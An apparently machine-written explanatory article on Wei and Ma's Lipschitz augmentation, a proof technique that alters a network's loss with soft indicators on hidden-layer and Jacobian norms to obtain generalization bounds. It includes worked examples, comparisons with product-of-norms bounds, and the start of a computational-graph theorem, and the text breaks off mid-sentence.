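# Controlling the worst-case Lipschitz constants of neural networks without changing the training loss

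## Why is a network's worst-case sensitivity so much larger than its typical sensitivity?

Wei and Ma (2020) introduced Lipschitz augmentation, a proof method that helps bound how often a neural network will err on data outside its training set, in *Data-dependent Sample Complexity of Deep Neural Networks via Lipschitz Augmentation*. When a training input changes slightly, a trained network's output usually changes by a moderate amount, but the simplest limit that holds for every possible input can be many orders of magnitude larger. To deal with this mismatch, Wei and Ma alter the loss, the number that scores how badly a network does on an example, so that its rate of change is controlled everywhere while its value on the training data stays the same. They use the altered loss only in the proof and do not change the network.

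### Lipschitz constants, Jacobians and norms

A feed-forward network is a chain of simple operations. Each layer multiplies a vector by a weight matrix, and between layers an activation function changes each entry of the vector separately. The ReLU, a very common activation, keeps positive entries and replaces negative ones with zero. With $L$ weight matrices the network is

$$f(x) = W_L\,\phi(W_{L-1}\,\phi(\cdots\phi(W_1x)\cdots)),$$

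where $x$ is the input, such as the pixel values of an image, and $\phi$ is the activation. Most networks also add a constant vector, the bias, after each multiplication. A bias shifts two inputs to a layer by the same amount and so leaves the distance between them alone, which is why the formulas here omit it.

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio of change in its output to change in its input. Formally it is the smallest $K$ for which

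$$\|f(u)-f(v)\| \le K\,\|u-v\| \quad\text{for all inputs } u \text{ and } v,$$

with $\|\cdot\|$ the ordinary length of a vector. The function $3x$ has Lipschitz constant 3, and the ReLU has 1. The sigmoid, an S-shaped activation, has 1/4, although some earlier papers give 1, an error that Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) correct in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*. The function $x^2$ has no finite constant, because its slope grows without limit. "Worst-case" refers to the constant over all possible inputs, and "local" to the constant near one input.

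For a function of many variables, the Jacobian plays the part of the slope. It is the matrix of partial derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs, or of one layer's values with respect to an earlier layer's. Take the function that sends $(x_1, x_2)$ to $(x_1^2,\ x_2/2)$. Where $x_1 = 1.5$, its Jacobian is

$$\begin{pmatrix}3 & 0\\ 0 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix triples the vector $(1,0)$ and halves $(0,1)$. The largest factor by which a matrix can stretch any vector is its operator norm, which is 3 here. For a weight matrix and Euclidean lengths, this is usually called the spectral norm. At $x_1 = 10$ the same function has a Jacobian of norm 20, so its local sensitivity depends heavily on the input.

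A theorem that Scaman and Virmaux (2018) use in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* connects the two ideas by showing that the worst-case Lipschitz constant equals the largest Jacobian norm over all inputs. Evaluating the Jacobian at a given input is routine, but Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the largest norm exactly is NP-hard even for a two-layer ReLU network, so no efficient algorithm exists unless P = NP. People therefore work with upper bounds.

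### The product of the layers' norms

The simplest upper bound comes from the chain rule. Differentiating the network layer by layer gives

$$J(x) = W_L\,D_{L-1}(x)\,W_{L-1}\cdots D_1(x)\,W_1,$$

where $D_i(x)$ is a diagonal matrix holding the slopes of the activations in layer $i$ at the input $x$. For the ReLU each slope is 0 or 1, so $D_i(x)$ can shorten a vector or leave it alone but never lengthen it. The norm of a product of matrices is at most the product of their norms. Hence, for every $x$,

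$$\|J(x)\| \le \|W_L\|\,\|W_{L-1}\|\cdots\|W_1\|.$$

The right-hand side does not involve $x$, so it also bounds the worst-case Lipschitz constant. Gouk, Frank and colleagues (2018), in *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity*, reach the same bound without derivatives. If one function stretches distances by at most $k_1$ and the next by at most $k_2$, applying both stretches them by at most $k_1k_2$. They warn that $k_1k_2$ need not be the smallest constant for the composed function, even when $k_1$ and $k_2$ are each the smallest for their own function.

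Suppose the first layer is the matrix above, which triples the first coordinate and halves the second. If the second layer does the same, the vector $(1,0)$ comes out nine times as long, so the bound of $3 \times 3 = 9$ is exact. If the second layer instead halves the first coordinate and triples the second, every vector comes out exactly 1.5 times as long without an activation in between, and a ReLU cannot increase this factor. The bound is still 9. A network reaches the product only if, for the same input, each layer's most-stretched vector leaves the activation in the direction that the next layer stretches most.

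In high dimensions, the directions that successive layers stretch most are unlikely to align unless something causes them to. Scaman and Virmaux analysed an idealised case where each layer stretches one random direction far more than any other. Even with the least favourable activation slopes, each activation layer then reduces the Lipschitz constant by a factor of about $\pi$. A network with five weight matrices has four activation layers between them, so the total reduction is a factor of about 100. Real layers stretch several directions strongly and are not independent of one another, so misalignment alone can be expected to reduce the constant by a factor of about 100 at most.

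The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants can also overestimate the network's true constant for reasons other than misalignment. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(1000x)$ followed by $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(-1000y)$. The product is a million, but $y$ is never negative, so $z$ is always zero and the true constant is 0. The paper also notes that dividing all the weights into a ReLU unit by a positive factor and multiplying the weights out of it by the same factor leaves the function unchanged. Increasingly large factors can make the product arbitrarily large. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore have very different products, depending on their weights.

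How fast the product of the layers' spectral norms grows with depth depends on the size of the individual norms. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Deterministic PAC-Bayesian Generalization Bounds for Deep Networks via Generalizing Noise-Resilience*, report that weight matrices in practice have spectral norms as large as 2 or 3. They explain that a matrix with the usual random initialisation has a spectral norm near 2, and training does not move the weights far from their initial values. The product therefore grows at least roughly like $2^L$ for a network with $L$ layers. With twenty layers, it is about a million if every norm is 2 and about 3.5 billion if every norm is 3.

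### How large the gap is

When the input has few dimensions, we can search the whole input space for the steepest point, then compare the product with both the true constant and the slopes found on the data. Scaman and Virmaux did this for small networks with two inputs. In *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, Khromov and Singh (2023) did it for a three-class classifier by sampling a million points of the input square. The table also includes a ten-layer network for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Its input space is too large to search exhaustively, so only a lower bound on the true constant is available.

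| Network | Product of norms | Estimated Lipschitz constant | Largest Jacobian norm on the data | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, 2 inputs | 33 | 6.6 | 4.4 | Scaman and Virmaux |
| 10 layers, 2 inputs | 19,248 | 17.1 | 10.0 | Scaman and Virmaux |
| 3-class classifier, 2 inputs | 389 | 144 | 136 | Khromov and Singh |
| 10 layers, MNIST images | 4.5 million | at least 108 | 38 | Scaman and Virmaux |

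In the cases researchers could check, most of the gap lies between the product and the true constant, which is within a factor of two of the sensitivity measured on the data. The size of the gap depends heavily on the network's depth. For a three-layer MNIST network, Kuang and colleagues found a product of 26.8, modestly above the 17.9 from a much more laborious method of bounding the constant. For ResNet50, a 50-layer image classifier, Khromov and Singh found a product about 40 orders of magnitude above the largest Jacobian norm on a sample of training images.

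Nobody knows the true constant for networks of that size. Khromov and Singh looked for inputs where a smaller, related network, ResNet18, is steeper by blending the thousand training images with the largest Jacobian norms. The norms at a million such blends were higher than on ordinary images, but less than twice as high. This is decent evidence about the region around the data, but it doesn't establish how steep the network is at inputs that look nothing like a photograph, which a worst-case guarantee also covers.

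Theory also gives some reason to think the product is misleading. For ReLU networks with random weights, *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves an upper bound of order $\sqrt{d\log(eL)}$ on the Lipschitz constant, where $d$ is the number of inputs and $L$ is the depth. Depth enters only through a logarithm, whereas a bound derived from earlier work grew like $2^L$. But training changes both the weights and the sensitivity. In one of Khromov and Singh's networks, the largest Jacobian norm on the data rose 63-fold during training, and the product rose 66-fold.

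A function's true worst-case slope can also be much larger than its typical slope. For example, $x + 1000\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-10)$ has slope 1 at every input below 10 and slope 1001 above. If all the training inputs lie between 0 and 1, no measurement at those inputs can reveal the steep part. So worst-case sensitivity may look large for two reasons. The usual bound assumes an alignment of layers that seldom occurs, and the network may have steep regions that the data never reach. Only the bound's contribution to the gap is well documented.

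### Margins and adversarial inputs

The Lipschitz constant matters for two reasons, both involving the margin. A classifier produces one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. If the scores are 2.0, 1.2 and 0.5 and the first class is correct, the margin is 2.0 − 1.2 = 0.8. If the second class is correct, the margin is 1.2 − 2.0 = −0.8 and the prediction is wrong.

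An adversarial input is an ordinary input with a small, deliberately chosen change that makes the network misclassify it. A small Lipschitz constant rules such changes out. If the network has constant $K$, a change of length $r$ moves each score by at most $Kr$, and so the margin by at most $2Kr$. With a margin of 0.8 and $K = 2$, no change shorter than 0.2 can alter the prediction. If the only available bound on $K$ is a million, the guaranteed distance shrinks to 0.0000004, which is too small to be useful for an image.

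The margin matters even without such a guarantee. In *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017) added random noise to images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The predicted label changed in 5.86% of cases for the hundred images with the lowest margins, and in 0.04% for images with high margins. Random noise is a much weaker test than a deliberate attack, so this result supports only the link between margin and stability.

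### Error on new data

The other reason is statistical. The generalisation gap is the expected loss on new data minus the average loss on the training data. The 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, is awkward to use in theorems that bound this gap because it jumps as the margin passes zero. The ramp loss removes the jump. It is 1 at margin zero or below, 0 at margin $\gamma$ or above, and linear in between. With $\gamma = 1$, a margin of 0.8 has ramp loss 0.2, and with $\gamma = 0.5$ it has ramp loss 0. The ramp loss is never below the 0-1 loss, so any upper bound on its expected value also bounds the error rate.

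Low training loss is weak evidence that a network will do well on new data if the network was chosen from an enormous class of functions, because some function in such a class would fit almost any data by chance. The covering number measures the size of the class as the smallest number of functions needed to approximate every function in it to a given accuracy.

The number of functions that can be told apart at a given accuracy grows exponentially with the maximum slope allowed. Take functions on the interval from 0 to 1 with slope at most $K$, approximated to an accuracy of 0.1. If we cut the interval into pieces of width $0.1/K$, a function can change by at most 0.1 over each piece, so an approximation needs to record little more than whether the function went up, went down or stayed level. With $K = 1$ there are ten pieces and roughly $3^{10}$, or about 59,000, patterns. With $K = 100$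 there are a thousand pieces and roughly $3^{1000}$ patterns. The count grows because values at a few points nearly determine a function when $K$ is small but leave it free to vary widely between those points when $K$ is large.

When inputs have many dimensions, a Lipschitz constant alone gives only a weak generalization bound. Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, note that such a bound shrinks only like $1/m^{1/d}$ for $m$ examples and $d$ input dimensions. MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each, and the 784th root of 60,000 is about 1.014, so using the whole training set instead of a single image would shrink the bound by only about 1.4 per cent.

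Bartlett and colleagues therefore use the layered structure. They approximate each weight matrix by a member of a finite list, one layer at a time. An error made in an early layer passes through all the later ones, which can magnify it by up to the product of their spectral norms, so the lists must be finer by that factor. Suppose that the $n$ training inputs have length at most $B$. Then with high probability, leaving out logarithmic factors and a small term for the chance of an unlucky sample, their theorem gives

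$$\text{error rate on new data} \;\lesssim\; \text{average ramp loss on training data} \;+\; \frac{B}{\gamma\sqrt n}\,\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{L}\|W_i\|\Big)\,C,$$

where $C$ is a correction factor that depends on other norms of the matrices and is never below 1.

Dividing by $\gamma$ is essential. Multiplying the last weight matrix by ten makes every margin ten times larger without changing any prediction. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out that if a bound rewarded large margins alone, anyone could claim perfect generalisation by rescaling the weights. In the bound above, the product also grows tenfold, so the two changes cancel.

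When Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with its true labels and again with random ones, the product of norms rose and fell with the difference between test and training error. Dividing the product by the margin removed its steady growth during training. But the bound is too weak to be useful at realistic depths. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound is informative only if its second term is below 1. With twenty layers of norm 2, and with $B$, $\gamma$ and $C$ all set to 1, that takes more than $2^{40}$ examples, about a trillion.

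### Why weight norms alone cannot do better

A cleverer proof with the same ingredients would not remove the product of matrix norms. Golowich and colleagues replaced an extra factor of $2^L$ in earlier results with $\sqrt L$, but their bounds still contain such a product. Their main bounds use Frobenius norms (the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries), which are at least as large as the spectral norms. They call it quite restrictive to assume that such products stay bounded as the depth grows.

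The explanation comes from lower bounds on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the best function in a class can match labels assigned by coin flips. Bartlett and colleagues proved that for the class of all ReLU networks whose spectral norms multiply to at most $r$, this complexity is at least proportional to $r$. Their proof reduces the problem to linear functions. Limiting the norms does not stop the layers' directions of greatest stretch from lining up, so the class includes networks that stretch some inputs by the full factor $r$, and a bound for the whole class has to cover them. Golowich and colleagues extended the result to a wider family of norms and concluded that dependence on the product is "generally inevitable". Their construction is less natural, since beyond one layer it needs an activation that does not act entry by entry, and it lets the prover choose the data points.

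Neither result implies that a particular trained network will do badly on new data. They apply only to bounds that describe the network by its weight norms and its margin on the examples. A bound that used more information about how the network behaves on those examples could avoid them. When Nagarajan and Kolter trained narrow networks of different depths $L$ on MNIST, the product of spectral norms grew like $2.15^L$, while most of the terms in their own bound, which they built from Jacobians and layer values on the training data, grew like $1.57^L$. Both rates are exponential, but at 28 layers they differ by a factor of several thousand.

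Such measurements are hard to use in a proof. The standard theorems require a class of functions fixed before anyone looks at the data. If we consider only networks whose Jacobian norms are small on the training set, and count how many functions it takes to cover them, the class changes with every new training set. We also can't assume that slopes measured at the training inputs hold elsewhere, and the function with the hidden slope of 1001 is a counterexample. Wei and Ma avoid both problems by keeping the class of networks fixed and writing limits on the measured Jacobian norms into the loss.

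## How can the loss be altered without changing its value on the training data?

An ordinary loss depends only on the scores that the network gives an input. Wei and Ma make it also depend on the hidden-layer norms and interlayer Jacobian norms at that input. A hidden-layer norm is the length of the vector of values in a hidden layer. An interlayer Jacobian norm is the most that one stretch of the network can magnify a small change. If any of these norms exceeds its limit, they raise the loss towards 1. The training loss does not change if every training example stays within the limits.

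### The soft indicator

The simplest way to write a limit into a formula is a factor that is 1 when the measured quantity is within the limit and 0 when it is above. Such a factor jumps at the limit, and a function with a jump has no finite Lipschitz constant. Wei and Ma therefore use a soft indicator, which falls gradually. For a measured quantity $t$ and a threshold $\kappa$ it is

$$I_\kappa(t)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } t\le\kappa,\\ 2-t/\kappa & \text{if } \kappa\le t\le 2\kappa,\\ 0 & \text{if } t\ge 2\kappa.\end{cases}$$

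With a threshold of 3, a Jacobian norm of 2 gives an indicator of 1, a norm of 4.5 gives 0.5, and a norm of 7 gives 0. The sloping part falls at a rate of $1/\kappa$, so a lower threshold makes the indicator steeper.

A hard cut-off is sometimes enough. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (2025) sets the loss to its maximum for every input longer than a chosen length. The proof still works despite this jump because it approximates the layers that act on the inputs, not the inputs themselves.

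### The augmented loss and its two properties

Let $\ell(x)$ be the original loss at an input $x$, with values between 0 and 1, such as the ramp loss. Let $P(x)$ be the product of all the soft indicators at that input. The augmented loss is

$$\tilde\ell(x) = 1 + (\ell(x)-1)\,P(x).$$

A reviewer for the NeurIPS conference, where Wei and Ma published the work, needed a few minutes to see why the formula has a $-1$ and a $+1$ in it. It is easier to read as a weighted average of the original loss and 1:

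$$\tilde\ell(x) = P(x)\,\ell(x) + (1-P(x))\cdot 1.$$

When $P(x)=1$, the average equals the original loss, and when $P(x)=0$, it equals 1, the worst possible value. For example, if the original loss is 0.2 and $P(x)=0.5$, the average is 0.6.

Subtracting the original loss gives

$$\tilde\ell(x)-\ell(x) = (1-\ell(x))\,(1-P(x)).$$

Both factors on the right lie between 0 and 1, so the augmented loss is never below the original. If every indicator is 1, then $P(x)=1$, so the second factor is 0 and the two losses are equal. This proves the two properties. Because the augmented loss is a weighted average, it also never exceeds 1, so the formula can be applied to it again. Augmenting with one indicator and then another gives the same loss as augmenting once with their product, so limits can be added one at a time in any order.

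The two properties are what make the altered loss useful. The first means that its expected value on new data is at least that of the original loss. The second means that the training averages agree, as long as every training example is within the limits. Hence

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[\ell]-\text{average}_{\text{train}}[\ell]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[\tilde\ell]-\text{average}_{\text{train}}[\tilde\ell],$$

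and any bound on the generalisation gap of the augmented loss is also a bound for the original.

The altered loss is an upper bound on the original loss because it goes up outside the limits. Ma (2022), in *Lecture Notes for Machine Learning Theory (CS229M/STATS214)*, gives a simplified version that multiplies the loss by an indicator, which makes it 0 there instead. That version is not an upper bound, since a network that was wrong at every input outside the limits would have a loss of 0 at all of them.

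### Which quantities have limits

Wei and Ma count each matrix multiplication and each activation as a separate layer. For a chain of $k$ layers, let $h_i(x)$ be the values of layer $i$, and let $J_{j\leftarrow i}(x)$ be the Jacobian of the stretch from layer $i$ to layer $j$, both included. The product of indicators is

$$P(x)=\prod_{i=1}^{k} I_{s_i}\big(\|h_i(x)\|\big)\prod_{1\le i\le j\le k} I_{\kappa_{j\leftarrow i}}\big(\|J_{j\leftarrow i}(x)\|\big),$$

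with a threshold $s_i$ for each hidden-layer norm and a threshold $\kappa_{j\leftarrow i}$ for each Jacobian norm. It covers every stretch of the network because the indicators are functions of the input too, and limits on all the stretches are what keep the indicators themselves from changing too fast.

Wei and Ma omit some of these factors when they apply the formula to neural networks. A single weight matrix needs no Jacobian factor because its Jacobian is the same at every input. A single activation with slope at most 1 needs none either, because its Jacobian norm never exceeds 1. They also limit hidden-layer norms only after activations. A network with twenty weight matrices still needs 19 limits on hidden-layer norms and 741 on Jacobian norms.

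Multiplying so many factors makes the augmented loss very strict. If an input exceeded each of the 741 Jacobian limits by just 1 per cent, every indicator would be 0.99, their product would be about 0.0006, and the augmented loss would be above 0.999. A gentler variant takes a maximum instead of a product. Hieu, Ledent and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization Analysis for Deep Contrastive Representation Learning*, describe it and credit it to earlier work by Ledent and colleagues. With $I_1,\dots,I_m$ for the individual indicators, it amounts to

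$$\max\big(\ell(x),\;1-I_1(x),\;\dots,\;1-I_m(x)\big).$$

The maximum has the same two properties. It is never below $\ell(x)$, because $\ell(x)$ is one of its entries, and it equals $\ell(x)$ when every indicator is 1, because the other entries are then all 0. With the 1 per cent excess, it would raise a loss of 0 to only 0.01.

### Choosing the thresholds

We can run the trained network on every training example and record the largest value of each norm. If we set each threshold at or above its recorded maximum, every indicator is 1 on every training example. The augmented loss then equals the original loss on each example, and therefore on average.

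Thresholds set exactly at the maxima would depend on the training data, which the standard theorems do not allow. Before seeing the data, Wei and Ma therefore list a grid of possible values for each threshold, each double the one before, and prove a bound for every combination of values. They divide the permitted probability of failure among the combinations, so that all the bounds hold at once with high probability. After training, they use the combination whose values lie just above the measured maxima, so each threshold is at most about twice the training maximum. For example, if a grid starts at 1/16 and the largest training value of some norm is 0.283, the threshold is 1/2. Covering every combination makes the small term in the bound that accounts for an unlucky sample grow roughly in proportion to the number of weight matrices.

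A few unusual training examples could force up the thresholds for all examples. Hieu and colleagues, who study networks trained to give similar inputs similar representations, let some examples exceed the thresholds. Augmentation can raise the loss of such an example by at most 1, so the bound on the gap grows by at most the share of examples that exceed a threshold. If 600 of 60,000 do, the bound grows by at most 0.01. That increase may be well worth accepting if those 600 have far larger Jacobian norms than the rest.

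Ma argues that measuring the norms on the whole population of possible inputs would be cheating, even though the network has to perform on that population. A bound that could use the true distribution could simply use the expected loss itself, which would make the bound uninformative.

### An altered loss is neither a penalty nor a constraint

Lipschitz augmentation is regularisation only in the mathematical sense of making an awkward function better behaved, and it does not regularise training. An indicator can lower $P(x)$ only at inputs that break a limit. The network's weights, worst-case Lipschitz constant and predictions at every input stay the same. The NeurIPS reviewers of Wei and Ma counted this in the paper's favour, and one noted that most earlier work had achieved such bounds only for a modified network.

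A penalty is an extra term in the quantity that training minimises. In Ma's notation, training minimises $\hat L(\theta)+\lambda R(\theta)$, where $\hat L$ is the average training loss, $\theta$ stands for the weights, $R$ measures the network's complexity and $\lambda$ sets how much that complexity counts. Training balances the two terms, so it usually arrives at different weights than it would without the penalty. Wei and Ma also train networks with such a penalty, which adds the squared size of the margin's Jacobian with respect to selected hidden layers wherever that square is at least 0.1. They took the idea of a cut-off from the augmented loss, but the penalty is a separate procedure, and its effect on test error is measured experimentally.

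A constraint restricts the weights or the architecture, for example by rescaling any weight matrix whose spectral norm exceeds a chosen value. This limits how fast the network's output can change around any input.

| | What it changes | The trained network's own Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|
| Altered loss | The function that the proof studies | Unchanged |
| Penalty | The objective, and through it the weights | Often lower, with no guaranteed limit |
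| Constraint | The weights or layers that training may use | Has a guaranteed limit |

Minimising the augmented loss directly would be a poor way to train. If the thresholds follow the network's own maxima, the augmented loss equals the original loss on every training example, so it has no extra effect on training. If the thresholds are fixed, any example that exceeded twice a limit would have a loss of exactly 1, and small changes to the weights would not alter it, so gradient descent would get no signal about how to bring the example back.

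### A worked example

A network with one input and one hidden unit is small enough to work through by hand. Its activation is tanh, an S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1, and both of its weights are 2:

$$F(x)=2\tanh(2x).$$

The slope of tanh changes gradually, but a ReLU's slope jumps, and even a soft indicator can jump when its input does.

The training data are $x=1$ with a positive label and $x=-1$ with a negative one. The margin, $F(x)$ for a positive example and $-F(x)$ for a negative one, is 1.928 at both training points. We use the ramp loss with $\gamma=1.928$, so the training loss is 0.

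The network's slope, $4(1-\tanh^2(2x))$, is 0.283 at the training points and 4 at zero, about fourteen times as much, because tanh is nearly flat at the training points and steepest at zero. Four of the interlayer Jacobians vary with the input, and their values at the training points are the thresholds: 0.071 for tanh alone, 0.141 from the input to tanh's output, 0.141 from tanh's input to the network's output, and 0.283 from the input to the network's output. The other two Jacobians are the weights, which are always 2 and so never exceed their thresholds.

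Now take a new positive example at $x=0.9$. The margin is 1.894, so the original loss is $1-1.894/1.928$, or about 0.018. The four Jacobians are 0.104, 0.207, 0.207 and 0.414, each about 1.466 times its threshold. Each soft indicator is therefore $2-1.466$, or about 0.534. The hidden-layer norms are smaller than at the training points, so their indicators are all 1. The product of the indicators is $0.534^4\approx 0.081$, and

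$$\tilde\ell(0.9)\approx 1+(0.018-1)\times 0.081\approx 0.92.$$

Doubling every threshold puts all four Jacobians back within their limits, and the loss returns to 0.018. The grid described above would have the same effect here, since it rounds the thresholds up to 1/8, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2.

| Positive example at | Original loss | Augmented loss, thresholds at the training maxima | Augmented loss, thresholds doubled |
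|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.210 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.044 | 1 | 0.270 |
| 0.9 | 0.018 | 0.920 | 0.018 |
| 1 (training point) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.532 | 0 |

The network classifies all five inputs correctly, so the augmented loss is a very pessimistic estimate of error away from the training points. At input 1.5, the network is flatter than at the training points and its margin is larger, but the loss still rises, mainly because the first layer's value is 3, above its limit of 2. The neural network version of the formula has fewer limits and gives lower losses of 0.85 at 0.9 and 0.03 at 1.5.

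The augmented loss is also steeper than the loss it replaces. The original is steepest at zero, where its slope is $4/1.928\approx 2.07$. With thresholds at the training maxima, the augmented loss rises from 0 at $x=1$ to 1 at about $x=0.82$, and its steepest slope is about 15.6. Doubling the thresholds moves this rise further from the data but reduces the steepest slope only to about 14.5. The alteration therefore increases the worst-case slope for this network, so any gain must come from depth.

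Applying $F$ repeatedly shows how that can happen. Each extra copy multiplies the slope at zero by 4, but every tanh stays nearly flat at the training points. The thresholds are again set to the training maxima, and $\gamma$ to the training margin. With three copies, the augmented loss has a steepest slope of 64, against 32 for the original loss. With four copies, the augmented loss is flatter, at 89 against 128, and with ten copies its steepest slope is about 236, against about 525,000. The original's steepest slope grows exponentially with depth. The augmented loss's steepest slope grows roughly linearly with depth, because each new layer adds more indicators that can change but the steep region near zero now has a constant loss of 1. This chain is a favourable case because it was designed to have small Jacobians at the training points. A network that was already steep at its training examples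 would have high thresholds, so augmentation would flatten much less of it.

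## Why is the altered loss Lipschitz even in the worst case?

A soft indicator that falls from 1 to 0 over a tiny distance makes the loss steeper. Wei and Ma ran into this problem in their first attempt, and they added the long list of limits on Jacobians to solve it.

### The first attempt

To bound the effect of a small error in layer $i$, a proof needs to know how fast the loss changes with that layer's values $h_i$. Wei and Ma therefore began by limiting exactly that derivative, along with the hidden-layer norms:

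$$1+(\ell(x)-1)\prod_{i=1}^{k} I_{s_i}\big(\|h_i(x)\|\big)\prod_{i=1}^{k} I_{\kappa_i}\big(\|\partial \ell/\partial h_i\|\big).$$

This needs one derivative limit per layer instead of one for every stretch of the network. They hoped the indicators would flatten the loss wherever it was too steep in some layer.

The trouble comes from the chain rule. If $J_m$ is the Jacobian of layer $m$ alone, then

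$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h_i}=\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h_k}\,J_k\,J_{k-1}\cdots J_{i+1}.$$

Each $J_m$ depends on the values entering layer $m$, which depend on $h_i$, so a change in $h_i$ can alter every factor at once. The indicator limits the size of the product but not how fast the product changes.

The soft indicator can be very steep even where the derivatives of the loss are small. Suppose that one layer multiplies a number $h$ by 1,000, giving $y=1000h$, and that the loss is $y^2/2$ near $h=0.000001$. At that point $y=0.001$, and the derivative of the loss is 0.001 with respect to $y$ and 1 with respect to $h$. Neither is large, but the derivative with respect to $h$ is $1{,}000{,}000\,h$, so it doubles if $h$ increases by one millionth. With a threshold of 1, the soft indicator falls from 1 to 0 over that distance, a slope of a million.

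Bounding such changes from the worst-case constants of the layers is possible but very costly. Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, proved a rule for it while studying robustness to adversarial inputs. Write $L_f$ for the Lipschitz constant of a function $f$ and $L_{Df}$ for that of its Jacobian, which they call the curvature constant. If $g$ is applied first and $f$ second, the curvature constant of the combination is at most

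$$L_{Dg}\,L_f+L_{Df}\,L_g^2.$$

The square appears because $g$ magnifies a change in the input twice, first before it reaches $f$'s Jacobian and again when the chain rule multiplies that Jacobian by $g$'s own. For ten layers, each with Lipschitz constant 2 and curvature constant 1, the product bound on the slope is $2^{10}$, or 1,024. Applying the rule layer by layer gives a curvature bound of 523,776, so controlling the indicators this way would replace one exponential bound with a larger one.

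### Limits on every stretch

The fix is to limit the Jacobian of every stretch of layers, from each layer $i$ to each later layer $j$, which gives the product $P(x)$ in the augmented loss described earlier. Each added indicator is another function that could be steep, but the fix works because the new limits also control one another.

A small change in $h_i$ affects the Jacobian of the stretch from layer $a$ to layer $b$ by changing the input of some layer $m$ inside the stretch, which alters $J_m$. The chain rule multiplies the altered $J_m$ by the Jacobian of the layers after it, up to $b$, and by the Jacobian of the layers before it, back to $a$. The size of the effect therefore depends on these two Jacobians and on the Jacobian from layer $i$ to the input of layer $m$, all of which already have limits. The only new quantity introduced by differentiating the indicators is the rate at which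 $J_m$ changes.

The factor of 1,000 in the example would now have its own threshold. If it occurred at the training inputs, the threshold would be at least 1,000, which would make the final bound large. If it occurred only at other inputs, the augmented loss would be 1 at those inputs.

Wei and Ma also dropped the limits on the derivative of the loss itself. The loss then only has to be Lipschitz, so they can use the ramp loss, which has corners where it has no derivative.

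Limiting only the hidden-layer norms would be simpler, and Hieu and colleagues prove a bound that way. Their proof needs no condition on how fast the activations' slopes change. But the layers between layer $l$ and a later layer $u$ can then magnify a change in layer $l$ by up to the product of their spectral norms. Their constant is the largest value, over all $u$, of this product divided by the threshold at $u$. Large hidden-layer norms at $u$ can offset the product but are not guaranteed to. Limits on the Jacobians replace the product with measured quantities.

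### Computational graphs

"Lipschitz in layer $i$" has no obvious meaning for the augmented loss. The original loss is determined by $h_i$, because all later layers are computed from it. The augmented loss also depends on Jacobians of earlier layers, which $h_i$ does not determine. Wei and Ma use computational graphs to state precisely what varies and what stays fixed. A NeurIPS reviewer wrote that the graphs looked like overkill at first.

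A computational graph is a diagram of a calculation in which each node is a variable and an arrow runs from one node to another if the second is calculated directly from the first. A composition rule at each node specifies how to calculate its variable. Friedrich Bauer introduced these graphs in 1974 to study how rounding errors spread. In a covering argument, we similarly track how the error from approximating one layer affects the output.

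An ordinary network is a chain of nodes $V_1,\dots,V_k$, where $V_i$ holds the values of layer $i$, followed by an output node for the loss. Wei and Ma add a node $J_i$ for each layer, which holds the Jacobian of that layer alone. Arrows run from $V_{i-1}$ to $J_i$ and from $J_i$ to the output. The output rule multiplies the Jacobians of consecutive layers to get the Jacobian of each stretch of layers, applies the soft indicators, and combines them with the loss.

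Releasing a node means cutting the arrows into it, so that it becomes a free input that can take any value. A graph is release-Lipschitz if we can release its internal nodes one at a time, each after the nodes it depends on, and at every stage the output is Lipschitz in the node just released, whatever values the other free nodes take. This condition is much stronger than being Lipschitz in $x$, because the free nodes can take combinations of values that no real input produces. The covering argument requires the stronger condition because it replaces layers with approximations, which can produce such combinations.

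The small network $F(x)=2\tanh(2x)$ from the earlier worked example has three layers, two multiplications with a tanh between them. Its nodes are

$$\begin{aligned}V_1&=2x, & V_2&=\tanh(V_1), & V_3&=2V_2,\\ J_1&=2, & J_2&=1-\tanh^2(V_1), & J_3&=2.\end{aligned}$$

The output rule limits six products: $J_1$, $J_2$, $J_3$, $J_2J_1$, $J_3J_2$ and $J_3J_2J_1$. When $V_1$ and $J_1$ are released, $V_1$ can take any value $v$ and $J_1$ any value $d$, so $d=3$ is allowed even though the real network always has $J_1=2$. The nodes $V_2$, $V_3$ and $J_2$ are still computed from $v$. With $d$ fixed, changing $v$ changes the loss through $V_3$ and four of the six indicators through $J_2$. The output's slope in $v$ must be bounded for every $d$. The threshold for $J_1$ is 2, so when $d$ is 4 or more, the indicator for $J_1$ is 0 and the output is 1 for every $v$, which gives a slope of 0.

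If we also release $V_2$ and $J_2$, we only have to calculate $V_3$ and $J_3$. Since $J_3$ is constant, a change in $V_2$ can then affect only the loss.

### The theorem

Wei and Ma's Theorem 6.2, numbered B.2 in the conference version, gives a Lipschitz constant for every node. It assumes that the original loss lies between 0 and 1 and has Lipschitz constant $c_j$ in $V_j$. It also assumes that the Jacobian of each layer $m$ changes at a rate of at most $\beta_m$ as the layer's input changes. The augmented loss is then release-Lipschitz, and its constant for the layer node $V_i$ is

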